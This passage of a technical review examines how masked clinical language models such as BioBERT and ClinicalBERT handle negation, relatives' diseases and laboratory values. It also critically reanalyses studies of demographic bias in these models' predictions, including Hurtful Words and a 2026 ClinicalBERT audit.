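| Second sentence negated | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Both sentences negated | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" added to second sentence | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

Standard BERT almost completely ignored the negation. Adding "very" changed its prediction far more often than adding "not". Large RoBERTa did best, but it still predicted the contradictory verb in 17% of cases when the first sentence was negative and 35% when the second was. It also changed its prediction in 43.5% of cases with two negatives, so it was responding partly to the presence of a negative word rather than to the combined meaning of the sentences.

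*Life after BERT* (2022) likewise found that RoBERTa was somewhat sensitive to negation. In one small test, it changed its answer for 33% of the negated sentences, while a version of ALBERT did so for only 5.5%. RoBERTa also learns by predicting masked words, so this kind of training seems able to teach a model something about negation.

Nobody appears to have run this test on Bio-LM, BioBERT or ClinicalBERT. Since Bio-LM follows RoBERTa's design, one might guess from the table that it handles negation better than the other two.

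### Chest pain and no chest pain

The clinical counterpart would compare two notes that differ only in whether the patient has "chest pain" or "no chest pain", with the diagnosis masked. A model that handles negation correctly should assign a lower probability to a heart attack in the second note. No published study seems to have done this with raw masked-token probabilities. The closest evidence comes from two individual cases in the work on adding hospital notes to database questions, where symptoms the patient denied had inconsistent effects on the model's predictions.

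Negation in notes also takes forms that a test based on "no" would miss. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the abbreviation "NAD", for "no abnormality detected", and the phrase "normal chest x-ray scan", which rules out an abnormality without a negative word.

Much more evidence exists on fine-tuned models, because hospitals need software that can tell whether a note confirms a condition or rules it out. *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes* (van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues, 2021) trained several models to label each condition in a discharge summary as present, possible or absent. For absent conditions, BERT scored an F1 of 94.3, and the best model, a version of ClinicalBERT trained on discharge summaries, scored 97.2. An older classifier without a pre-trained language model had already reached 93.9, so most of the task requires little more than spotting common cue words.

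Uncertain diagnoses were harder to classify. The older classifier scored 64.3 on "possible" conditions, BERT scored 70.4 and the best model scored 78.6. Pre-training on medical text helped more here, probably because doctors express doubt in more varied ways than they express absence.

The best model's results varied on other kinds of text. Its score for absent conditions was 97.7 on radiology reports from MIMIC-III, but 89.2 on physicians' letters and 84.5 on scientific publications. The score for letters is a rough estimate because they contained only 66 absent conditions.

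Its mistakes suggest that it had learned a set of familiar cues. About 20% of them involved a cue far from the condition, as in a sentence that mentions a rash and ends with "is now resolved". Another 5% involved misspellings such as "probalbe". The largest share, about 45%, came from inconsistent labels. For instance, when a condition was described as "consistent with" the findings, annotators had sometimes marked it as present and sometimes as possible.

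More recent work confirms that fine-tuned encoders do well on this task. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, ALBERT and ClinicalBERT on 4,200 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The models had to recognise when alert terms such as "fracture" or "tumor" did not refer to an actual or suspected abnormality. All three reached an F1 between 98.2 and 98.5. GPT-5.3 Chat, a generative model, scored 97.4 when given only ten examples. With thousands of labelled reports, medical pre-training evidently made little difference. Reports on the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the encoders' scores somewhat.

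These encoders all use designs from 2018 to 2020. No negation results appear to be available for BioClinical ModernBERT or Clinical ModernBERT, the medical encoders released in 2025.

Negation still causes errors in some newer generative systems. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tested two small models that interpret chest X-rays, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with multiple-choice questions whose options included both a finding and its negation. The models confused some findings with their opposites, and still did so in all 16 tests that reworded "No X".

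### A relative's disease

The note "Father had MI at 42" contains the abbreviation for a heart attack, but the patient may never have had one. A model that mainly matches words could attribute the father's heart attack to the patient.

Kassner and Schütze found that masked models are easily distracted. They took questions that the large version of BERT had answered correctly and put a plausible wrong answer before each one. When "Lexus is owned by ___" became "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", BERT changed its answer from "Toyota" to "Microsoft". In the largest group of questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, whereas a randomly chosen word lowered it only to 78%. Even with 20 neutral sentences between the distracting word and the question, accuracy was 59%. A relative's illness in a patient's note is much the same kind of distraction, but there seems to be no test that moves a disease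 from the patient to a relative and measures the change in masked-token probabilities.

The closest experiment used a blank but also trained the model to fill it. In *Trustworthy assertion classification through prompting*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) added a short prompt, such as "pneumonia is ___", after each sentence from a note. They restricted the answers to a few words, such as "positive" and "negative", each of which stood for a category. The categories included conditions that were present, absent, possible, another person's, or hypothetical, as in "Return to the emergency room if he experiences any chest pain". The table compares this method with an ordinary classifier built on ClinicalBERT.

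| Status of the condition | Training examples | Ordinary classifier, F1 | Filling a blank, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4,624 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Absent | 1,596 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| Possible | 309 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Hypothetical | 382 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Another person's | 89 | 0.0 | 87.5 |
| Conditional, as in a drug's possible side effect | 73 | 0.0 | 48.5 |

The score of 0.0 for another person's conditions probably reflects the small number of training examples. Systems from 2010, which had no pre-trained language model, scored between 82 and 87 on this category in a similar comparison. ClinicalBERT's ordinary classifier seems never to have predicted the two rarest categories, and filling a blank made better use of the few examples. Wang and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on the same training notes, so the score of 87.5 is weak evidence of what masked pre-training alone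 teaches about family history.

The researchers then deleted the words that indicate a condition's status, such as "very likely" before "an asthma exacerbation". The blank-filling model's confidence fell more than the ordinary classifier's, which suggests that the blank-filling model relied more on the words a person would use to judge the status. Researchers can also look for bias this way, by changing only a patient's sex or race.

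### Laboratory values

Test results were the hardest starting point in DisKnE, with scores of 31 to 37. In one example, the model is given the levels of three substances that leak from damaged heart muscle and must infer a poor blood supply to the heart. To do this, it has to know both what the tests are for and which values are abnormal.

Numbers are difficult for language models because a vocabulary contains them only as strings of characters, with nothing to show that 84 is close in value to 85. Before BERT was released, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) found in *Numeracy for Language Models* that handling numbers separately from words reduced perplexity on the numbers in clinical text by a factor of about 100.

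Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, gave masked models sentences such as "85mg/dL of Glucose is ___" and had them choose between "normal" and "abnormal". This is close to a direct masked-token test, except that they retrained the blank-filling layer on about 201,000 examples of the task while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The training numbers ranged from 0.01 to 100. One test set used the same range, and another extended it to 0.001–1,000.

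Park and colleagues also tested a signal that marks each digit's position in a number, training it along with the output layer. The table gives accuracy with and without this signal. The first row gives the accuracy of always answering "normal".

| Model | Same range (%) | Wider range (%) | Same range, digit signal (%) | Wider range, digit signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 58.6 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 65.9 |
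| Random parameters | 62.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 66.3 |
| BERT | 77.2 | 67.5 | 95.3 | 62.6 |
| BioBERT | 87.0 | 64.2 | 98.4 | 61.9 |
| BlueBERT | 77.1 | 69.0 | 94.3 | 66.1 |

On the wider range, BioBERT did slightly worse than always answering "normal", so its 87.0% on the familiar range, ten points above BERT, is weak evidence that it had learned normal ranges from biomedical papers. With the digit signal, even BERT reached 95.3% on the familiar range but fell below the baseline on the wider one. BERT's pretraining text is unlikely to have included enough about laboratory tests for it to learn nearly all the normal ranges, so it must have learned many of them from the 201,000 training examples.

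Small changes in wording also lowered accuracy. When Park and colleagues used several phrasings of the question, BERT's accuracy on the familiar range fell from 77.2% to 66.4% and BioBERT's from 87.0% to 75.2%. Converting measurements to units without prefixes, so that milligrams became grams, lowered BioBERT's accuracy to 77.6%, although the quantities were the same. Park and colleagues concluded that knowledge of a normal range is closely tied to the unit in which people usually report the test.

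The models were better at comparing two measurements than at converting them. BioBERT correctly chose between "larger" and "smaller" 90.1% of the time. It was right 73.0% of the time when judging whether two measurements, such as 3.5 g and 3,500 mg, were the same or different; always answering "different" would have scored 51.7%. A model that can't reliably match grams with milligrams could misread a dose by a factor of a thousand.

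BlueBERT did worse than BioBERT on both of these tasks, even though it was also trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. Park and colleagues suggest that untidy clinical text may make a model worse at handling measurements. However, their tests only cover whether a measurement is "normal" or "abnormal". There appears to be no masked-token test that changes a single laboratory value in a patient's note and checks whether the predicted disease changes too. There also appear to be no published results on laboratory values for the 2025 encoders.

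Recent work on numbers in clinical notes has moved to generative models. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on 1,624 questions about patients' measurements. Most were more than 85% accurate at finding a value in a note, but some scored below 15% when they had to compare values or combine several. Further training on medical data sometimes lowered scores by more than 30% relative to the original model.

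## Probabilities compared with disease frequency and across patient groups

When doctors consider a diagnosis, they start from how common the disease is among similar patients. Testing whether a masked language model could do the same requires distinguishing three quantities: the probability the model gives to a word, how often writers use that word in the same context, and how many people have the disease. Training brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequency of words in text. That frequency differs from how common the disease is because writers mention some diseases and some patients disproportionately often.

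### Default diagnoses and actual prevalence

Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, gave four models short sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with ___". BioBERT's top prediction was malaria for young people, old people, women and all five racial groups in the study. For men it was tuberculosis, with malaria second. Neither disease is common in the United States, but both are the subject of many research papers, the kind of text BioBERT was trained on.

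ClinicalBERT, which was further trained on intensive care notes, ranked "pneumonia" first for every group except Asian patients, for whom it ranked "anxiety" first. Pneumonia is a more sensible guess for a hospital patient, but it is far from the most common diagnosis. *Hurtful Words* reports that about 14% of a large group of MIMIC-III patients had pneumonia and 41% had hypertension. However, ClinicalBERT could not have predicted "hypertension" for a single blank, because BERT's vocabulary splits the word into two tokens.

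Lehman and colleagues, too, found that a model's ranking of conditions was only weakly related to how common they were in the hospital's own records. No study appears to have compared a masked model's ranking of diseases with national prevalence.

### Disease mentions in web text

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) compares text with US disease figures on a much larger scale, though the models it tests are generative. The researchers searched 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia and other sources for 18 diseases, and counted how often a word for a race or gender appeared within 50 words of a disease's name.

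| Group | Share of race or gender mentions near a disease (%) | Share of US population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7 | 57.8 |
| Black | 45.7 | 12.1 |
| Hispanic | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| Asian | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Men | 56.4 | 49.1 |
| Women | 43.6 | 50.9 |

Hansen and colleagues compared the mentions with the actual make-up of patients and found that words for Black people were too frequent for every disease except hepatitis B. The higher rates of some of these diseases among Black people therefore do not explain the gap.

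Part of the excess may come from uses of "black" as a colour. Writers also tend to leave race out when a patient is white, so "white" appears less often than white patients do. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a race term nearby, so a model learns its racial associations from a small and unusual part of the text. Gender terms appeared near 43% of mentions overall and over 60% in Wikipedia and books, the two kinds of text that BERT was trained on.

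The text did not fully predict GPT-4's output. When asked to invent patients, GPT-4 overrepresented Black people even more than the text did, especially for hypertension, HIV, lupus and prostate cancer. It also made too many tuberculosis patients Hispanic, although the text mentioned Hispanic people too rarely with the disease. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may reach such associations through an intermediate idea, such as poverty.

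Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, could check models against the exact text they had learned from. Pythia and Mamba, two families of generative models, trained only on a public collection called The Pile. For each of 89 diseases, the researchers scored ten sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by the model's average score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

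$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $A$ is the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Six racial groups make 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 12 of them and disagree on 3, tau is 0.6. Men and women make only one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1.

The models' rankings followed the counts in the text, regardless of model size or design, and matched real prevalence poorly. This supports the theoretical prediction that a model learns the frequencies in its text. Chen and colleagues could compare the rankings with prevalence for only 15 of the 89 diseases, because they found no usable US figures for the rest. They also could not filter out phrases such as "white blood cells" at this scale, so some of the racial counts are wrong.

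Web text is also a poor match for hospital language. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that models handle clinical jargon better when it appears often in their pre-training text, but that much of the jargon common in clinical notes is rare there.

Newer generative models still do not match disease prevalence. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models answer questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups, including a depression scale that runs from 0 to 24. Of the simulated patients with raised scores, 97.3% met a basic rule for diagnosing depression, so most of them looked plausible individually. But average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points above US survey figures in every group that had a benchmark, and 18.2% of simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared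 with 7.5% of adults.

The simulated differences between groups were also wrong. In the survey, Black adults scored slightly higher than white adults (3.24 against 2.91). Keough's figures imply the reverse order in the simulation, with averages of about 7.0 for Black adults and 7.2 for white adults. Depression has become more common since most of the survey data were collected, but comparing the simulation with the latest survey reduced its excess by only about one point.

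### The log probability bias score

Comparing men and women with the same disease avoids some of these difficulties, because the disease's name and the amount written about it stay the same. *Hurtful Words* used this approach to find out what hospital notes teach a masked model. The researchers continued SciBERT's training on MIMIC-III notes, then compared the model before and after. (The result is a separate model from ClinicalBERT.)

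They wrote sentences in the style of the notes, such as "this is a 82 yo [GEND] with a discharge diagnosis of htn", where "htn" is short for hypertension. The model had to fill the gender slot. Its raw probabilities would mix two things: the effect of the diagnosis, and the model's general preference for "man" or "woman" in such a sentence. The log probability bias score removes the second by dividing by a reference, or prior, probability:

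$$\text{score}(w) = \log\frac{p_w}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

The numerator is the probability of the gender word $w$ when the diagnosis is visible, and the denominator is its probability when the diagnosis is hidden too. If adding "htn" raises the probability of "man" from 4% to 6% and lowers that of "woman" from 4% to 3%, the scores are 0.41 and −0.29. A score of zero means that the diagnosis doesn't change that word's probability, even if the model gives the other gender a much higher probability in both cases.

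The algorithm printed in the paper does not quite match this description. It inserts the diagnosis before calculating the reference, and the gender word before calculating the other probability. Followed literally, it would compare the probability of the gender word when hidden with its probability when visible. The paper takes the score from a 2019 method by Kurita and colleagues, which hides the diagnosis when calculating the reference, so the published figures probably follow that method.

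### Before and after training on hospital notes

The table gives the average scores for eight topics, along with the share of men among the patients whose discharge notes mentioned each topic.

| Topic | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after | Patients who are men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 0.202 | 0.313 | 0.021 | −0.515 | 57.4 |
| Heart disease | 0.204 | 0.333 | 0.264 | −0.352 | 58.7 |
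| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.205 | −0.865 | 56.3 |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 0.070 | 0.032 | −0.636 | −1.357 | 51.9 |
| Analgesics (painkillers) | 1.295 | 2.127 | −0.077 | 0.105 | 56.9 |
| HIV | 0.129 | 0.317 | 0.616 | −1.247 | 64.6 |
| Hypertension | 0.413 | 0.437 | 0.440 | −0.402 | 55.8 |
| Mental illness | −0.414 | −0.164 | 0.084 | −0.263 | 48.4 |

Before the extra training, men's and women's scores differed significantly for only two topics, heart disease and mental illness, and both differences leaned towards women. Afterwards, they differed significantly for all seven topics other than analgesics, and every difference leaned towards men.

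The number of sentences per topic ranged from 256 to 18,000, and many were small variations on one another, so statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In SciBERT, a gap of 0.13 for heart disease was significant with 18,000 sentences, while a gap of 0.83 for analgesics was not significant with 480. The rise from two topics to seven is more reliable because each topic's sentences were the same before and after.

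*Hurtful Words* concludes that the model absorbed the gender associations of the notes, where men are the majority for most of these topics. But men are also the majority of patients overall, at about 56% of the adult records that the study used for its prediction tasks. Men make up a similar share of hypertension patients (55.8%), so an ideal model of these notes should hardly shift towards either gender when the text contains "htn".

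Subtracting the women's score from the men's gives a rough check of this. The difference is the logarithm of the factor by which the diagnosis changes the odds of "man" against "woman". For hypertension after training, the difference is 0.842, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3. The factor expected from the patients is the odds of being a man among those with the condition, divided by the odds among all patients. The next table gives both for each topic.

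| Topic | Expected from the patients | SciBERT | After training on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| Heart disease | 1.11 | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| Diabetes | 1.01 | 0.86 | 2.92 |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 0.85 | 1.04 | 2.06 |
| Analgesics | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| HIV | 1.43 | 0.83 | 6.44 |
| Hypertension | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.32 |
| Mental illness | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.41 |

By this calculation, training on the notes moved the model further from the hospital's gender balance for every topic except analgesics. The model seems to have learned some real differences between conditions, since HIV has by far the largest factor in both the first and last columns and mental illness has one of the smallest. There is also a general shift towards men, by roughly a factor of two. Perhaps any clinical abbreviation makes the sentence look more like a hospital note and so raises the probability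 of "man". The factors are approximate because each score averages over several words and many sentences, and because the 56% comes from a slightly different group of patients.

The model departs most clearly from the notes on mental illness. Women made up 51.6% of the patients labelled with a mental illness, and SciBERT already leaned towards women, but training on the notes moved the model towards men. Simply copying the majority gender for each condition would not produce that result.

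### Hypertension in men and women

Hypertension shows why even an accurate reading of the notes can mislead. Its prevalence in the US population is roughly equal for men and women. Among the MIMIC-III patients, it affected 42.4% of women and 40.0% of men. (The paper's appendix prints these the other way round, but only in this order do they average to its overall figure of 41.1%.) Most patients with hypertension were still men, because the hospital's intensive care units treated more men:

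$$P(\text{man} \mid \text{hypertension}) = \frac{0.400 \times 0.561}{0.411} \approx 0.55$$

A model that fills the gender slot with "man" 55% of the time correctly matches the proportion of men among these patients. Yet men are at lower risk than women, even in this hospital. The bias score tests whether the model can guess a patient's gender from a diagnosis, but a doctor needs the probability of the diagnosis given the patient's gender.

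Some generative models skew in the same direction much more strongly. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models by having them write clinical cases for medical education. In one model's cases, 79.2% of hypertension patients were male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

### Gaps in 57 prediction tasks

A skewed guess about a pronoun matters more if it also affects predictions about patients, so *Hurtful Words* trained small classifiers on the model's representations of real notes, without changing the model. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify 28 categories of disease, each from a patient's full notes and from the first note alone. The categories were 25 groups of diseases, plus any acute disease, any chronic disease and any disease at all.

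The main measure was the recall gap, the difference between two groups in the share of true cases that the classifier finds:

$$\text{recall gap} = \frac{F_1}{C_1} - \frac{F_2}{C_2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of true cases in each group and $F$ is the number of those cases the classifier finds. With 57 tasks and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps per comparison, so the appendix also reports the count with a correction for multiple tests.

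| Group | Tasks with a significant gap | Of these, favouring the group (%) | Tasks after correction | Of these, favouring the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 62 | 6 | 30 |
| English speakers | 7 | 29 | 1 | 100 |
| White patients | 4 | 75 | 0 | – |
| Black patients | 5 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 62 | 6 | 50 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 85 | 35 | 83 |
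| Medicaid patients | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Privately insured patients | 15 | 7 | 12 | 8 |

The main text reports that recall gaps favour men, but most of the gender gaps that remain after the correction favour women. The disadvantage for Hispanic patients is more robust, since all seven gaps remain and none favours them. The count for Medicare patients rises from 33 to 35. A correction of this kind should not raise the count, so the two counts probably come from slightly different tests.

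The most gaps were between insurance groups, and age may explain many of them. Medicare mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, who have more of these diseases. A classifier that rates older people as higher-risk will flag more of them, finding more true cases but also raising more false alarms. This fits the results, since the classifier nearly always had higher recall and lower specificity (the share of people without a disease whom it correctly clears) for Medicare patients. Such a gap need not come from anything the language model learned about insurance, but it could still harm younger patients whose illness the classifier misses.

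The researchers also tried to remove gender information from the model. During pre-training, a second network predicted the patient's gender from the model's representations, and the training rewarded the model when those predictions were wrong. This lowered the number of significant recall gaps from 13 to 9 and left the other kinds of gap unchanged. A new classifier could still identify gender from the resulting representations with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before.

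Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, had more success, reducing biases without harming performance on other tasks. But they measured bias with benchmarks that test the language model itself, and *Hurtful Words* suggests that gaps in clinical predictions are harder to remove.

### A 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

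Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about where bias comes from. The audit used 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and inserted eight descriptions, from "white male" to "Asian female". This time the hidden word described the patient's behaviour, as in "The [DEMOGRAPHIC] patient became [MASK] when attempts were made to reposition them." For words such as "agitated" and "refused", the score was the difference from the same sentence about a white man:

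$$\log P(w \mid S, D) - \log P(w \mid S, \text{white male})$$

where $S$ is the sentence and $D$ the description. For a second set of words about patients' decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed", Soetan compared the probabilities directly.

Soetan then compared each difference in probability with how often the word appears in the notes of patients from each racial group. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Of 32 differences that Soetan reported as significant, 21 were in the opposite direction from the difference in word frequency. Soetan concluded that the bias is mainly "model-generated rather than data-inherited", and that rebalancing the training text would probably not be enough to remove it.

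The count of 32 is inconsistent with the rest of the paper, which lists only 17 significant results and elsewhere gives 17 as the total. The larger number matches the 24 comparisons of eight words across three racial groups, significant or not, plus the eight significant results for decision words. Using only the 17 strengthens the headline figure. One of them compares white women with white men, for which the paper gives no word counts, and 13 of the other 16 conflict with the word counts in the notes.

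A more serious weakness is that the word counts appear to come from very small samples. All the rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, and all those for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76, which is what samples of roughly 2,400 and 2,100 tokens would produce. The same reasoning gives about 13,000 tokens for Black patients and 89,000 for white patients, whereas ClinicalBERT was trained on about half a billion words.

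With samples this small, a single occurrence of a word can determine whether the model's probabilities match the notes. "Agitated" seems to have appeared six times in the Black patients' sample, compared with an expected 5.7 at the white patients' rate. The audit counts this as a higher rate for Black patients, so ClinicalBERT's lower probability counts as a contradiction. By this estimate, 7 of the 13 contradictions rest on a difference of less than one occurrence. The paper also gives two inconsistent sets of figures for "compliance", which is more common for Black patients in one and for white patients in the other.

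The significance tests are also fragile. Nine of the 17 p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.05. Soetan states that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but a result with a p-value of 0.050 could do so only if every test had been significant, and the paper mentions some that were not. If the audit ran one test for each word and each of the seven comparison groups, it ran about 100 tests, and only three or four results would remain significant after the correction. The test statistics also imply about 5 to 20 sentences per word, far fewer than 98.

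The results most likely to hold up are those for "requested" and "agreed". ClinicalBERT gave both words lower probabilities after "black male" or "black female" than after "white male". This is worrying because it makes the model less likely to describe Black patients as taking part in decisions about their care.

Even for these words, the comparison with the notes does not show that the model created the bias. ClinicalBERT's training data did not include the database field that records a patient's race. It included race only when a clinician wrote it in a note, which happens occasionally, often in an opening line about why the patient came in. A note about a Black patient may contain "refused" many times without the word "black" nearby. An ideal masked model would match how often "refused" follows "black male patient" in a sentence, which the audit did not count. Soetan acknowledges that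 such descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the word counts ignore context.

"Amplification" is also a misleading name for these results. A model amplifies a pattern when it exaggerates a difference already in its text, as may have happened with the hypertension and HIV scores in *Hurtful Words*. If the model's difference is in the opposite direction, the model has reversed the pattern or learned something else. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One tested whether diagnoses predict gender words, the other tested whether race and gender words predict behaviour, and neither found that the model simply copies the proportions among the patients.

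### Gender and mental illness

SciBERT associated mental illness more with women before training on notes and more with men afterwards. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast between other models. They hid the subject of sentences such as "___ has depression" and "___ takes medication for depression", using 11 mental illnesses and 11 other conditions. They added up the probabilities of pronouns, nouns such as "mother", and common first names, rather than testing one pair of words.

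RoBERTa, which learned mostly from web text, gave female words a total probability of 32% and male words 19% in the sentences about mental illness. The gap was 4 percentage points for the other conditions, so most of the 13-point gap was specific to mental illness. The gap was wider in sentences about getting treatment, at 34% to 19%.

Further training changed the pattern in different ways. MentalRoBERTa, which was trained further on mental health discussions from Reddit, had a gap of only 5 points, partly because it often filled the blank with "OP", Reddit's term for the person who started a discussion. Clinical Longformer, a model for long documents trained on hospital notes, favoured men by 14% to 10%. The difference was slightly larger for the other conditions, at 14% to 9%, so the model seems to favour men in general. More than half of its probability went to neutral words such as "patient".

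A smaller gap between men and women did not mean less stereotyping. Lin and colleagues also adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure stigma into sentences such as "I would feel aggravated by a ___ who has schizophrenia". In the sentences about anger, MentalRoBERTa gave female phrases a probability of 25% and male phrases 14%. It also linked blame and pity more with women than with men. In sentences about offering help, all three models gave female phrases higher probabilities than male ones. The researchers think this reflects a tendency to overlook men's mental health.

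It is harder to decide whether the 32% and 19% are wrong. Women receive more mental health diagnoses than men, but men are less likely to seek help and more likely to go undiagnosed. The model could match the number of diagnoses and still underestimate how many men are ill. The study also combined the 11 illnesses, which differ in how they affect men and women. Lin and colleagues warn against using their test to choose between models.

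### Measures that disagree

Kim, Kim and Johnson showed how much a finding of bias can depend on the measure. They tested whether biomedical models share an assumption documented among doctors, that women and young people are less likely to have coronary artery disease. They also tested whether the models link cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine or treat the heart, more with men and white patients.

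Their first measure hides the word for the group and records its probability given the rest of the sentence. The second keeps that word visible, hides each of the other words in turn, and adds up their log probabilities. A higher value on either measure means a stronger association.

| Topic | Group | Probability of the group word (per million) | Log probability of the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
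| Coronary artery disease | Women | 85.8 | −65.1 |
| Coronary artery disease | Men | 60.8 | −64.1 |
| Coronary artery disease | Young | 7.3 | −74.7 |
| Coronary artery disease | Old | 4.2 | −68.8 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | Women | 4.1 | −80.6 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | Men | 9.6 | −80.9 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | White | 0.09 | −89.2 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | Black | 0.03 | −87.8 |

The two measures disagree in all four comparisons. For coronary disease, the first is higher for women and the young, while the second is higher for men and the old. Part of the reason may be that the first measure has no reference probability, so a word that is common in any sentence of that form will score well whatever the disease. The second depends on how naturally every other word fits with the group word, including words unrelated to medicine. Masked models can also give contradictory probabilities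 depending on which word is hidden, so even careful versions of the two measures might disagree.

More generally, the study measured how much a model's predicted diagnoses overlap between groups, with 1 meaning identical lists. Between men and women, the overlap was 0.91 for BioBERT and 0.71 for BERT. Between races, it was 0.69 for BioBERT and 0.79 for BERT. The researchers therefore describe the biomedical models as less biased than BERT on gender but more biased on race and age.

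For age, low overlap between the answers for different patient groups is doubtful evidence of bias. BERT had the highest overlap between young and old patients, at 0.90, and so counts as the least biased by this measure. Clinical Longformer had the lowest, at 0.78, partly because its first three answers included depression for the young and dementia for the old, which a doctor would consider better. High overlap can also occur when a model hardly uses the description of the patient, as BioBERT's repeated "malaria" suggests.

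### Changing the patient in real notes

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested the effect on diagnoses more directly. They took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, along with any pronouns. Three models, fine-tuned on the same records, then predicted the patient's diagnoses and risk of dying in hospital. The models were BioBERT, PubMedBERT and CORe, a version of BioBERT with extra training on patient outcomes.

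In the unaltered ethnicity setting, where the notes mention no ethnicity, the average predicted risk of death was 33% for PubMedBERT, 24% for CORe and 12% for BioBERT. The patients were the same for all three models, so at most one of these averages can be right. In a similar set of MIMIC-III patients in *Hurtful Words*, 13% died in hospital. PubMedBERT's average was the furthest from that rate, yet it had the best AUC, 84.3%, against 82.6% for BioBERT. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model can have the highest AUC and still overstate everyone's risk.

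Changing the patient's gender shifted the models' predicted diagnoses by only about a tenth of the difference between genders in the training records. Such a small effect is desirable if the rest of the note already contains most of the relevant information. Some of the effects made medical sense. For example, BioBERT rated urinary tract disorders as less likely in men, who get fewer of them because of their anatomy.

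Describing a patient as transgender lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models and, in PubMedBERT, the probability of many diagnoses. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, most of them fairly young, so the models could rate an older transgender patient as healthier than the notes warrant. BioBERT and CORe rated many diagnoses as less likely when the note described the patient as African American, which could lead doctors to order fewer tests for these patients.

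The models' predictions for patients of different ages showed that they had difficulty with numbers. The predictions generally followed the trends in the training data, with kidney failure becoming more likely in older patients and drug abuse less likely. But the predicted risk of an irregular heartbeat was higher at 73 than at 74. The models seem to have learned about each age as a separate token instead of as a point on a scale.

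The three models share a design and fine-tuning data, so van Aken and colleagues attribute the variation between them to pre-training. PubMedBERT was the most accurate, but its predictions also changed most when words for gender and ethnicity changed, so choosing a model by its overall score would have selected the most sensitive one.

Newer generative models vary in a similar way. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) changed patients' race and sex in emergency cases and asked several models how urgently each patient needed care. Llama 3.1 70B gave American Indian men the highest priority of any group, while Claude 3 Haiku gave them the lowest.

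### When a group difference is medically right

Equal probabilities for every group would be wrong for many diseases. Lupus, an autoimmune disease, is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would underestimate its probability in women and overestimate it in men. Hansen and colleagues point out that this accurate association becomes harmful if a model treats lupus as a disease that only women get.

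Bayes' theorem shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a disease affects 9 in 10,000 women and 1 in 10,000 men, and a patient has a set of findings 1,000 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. A woman with these findings has about a 47% chance of having the disease, and a man about 9%. The difference is justified, but 9% is easily high enough to warrant a test. If the model had exaggerated the difference in rates tenfold by putting the rate in men at 1 in 100,000, it would give the man about a 1% chance, and a doctor who relied on it might not order the test.

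The right difference in probability between patient groups also depends on what else the note contains. In the same example, a test result that multiplied the odds of the disease by another 1,000 would raise the probability to about 99.9% for the woman and 99% for the man. If a model still gave the man a much lower probability, it would be giving his sex too much weight relative to the other evidence. Averages over thousands of notes, like those of van Aken and colleagues, cannot show whether this happens in notes where the diagnosis should be clear.

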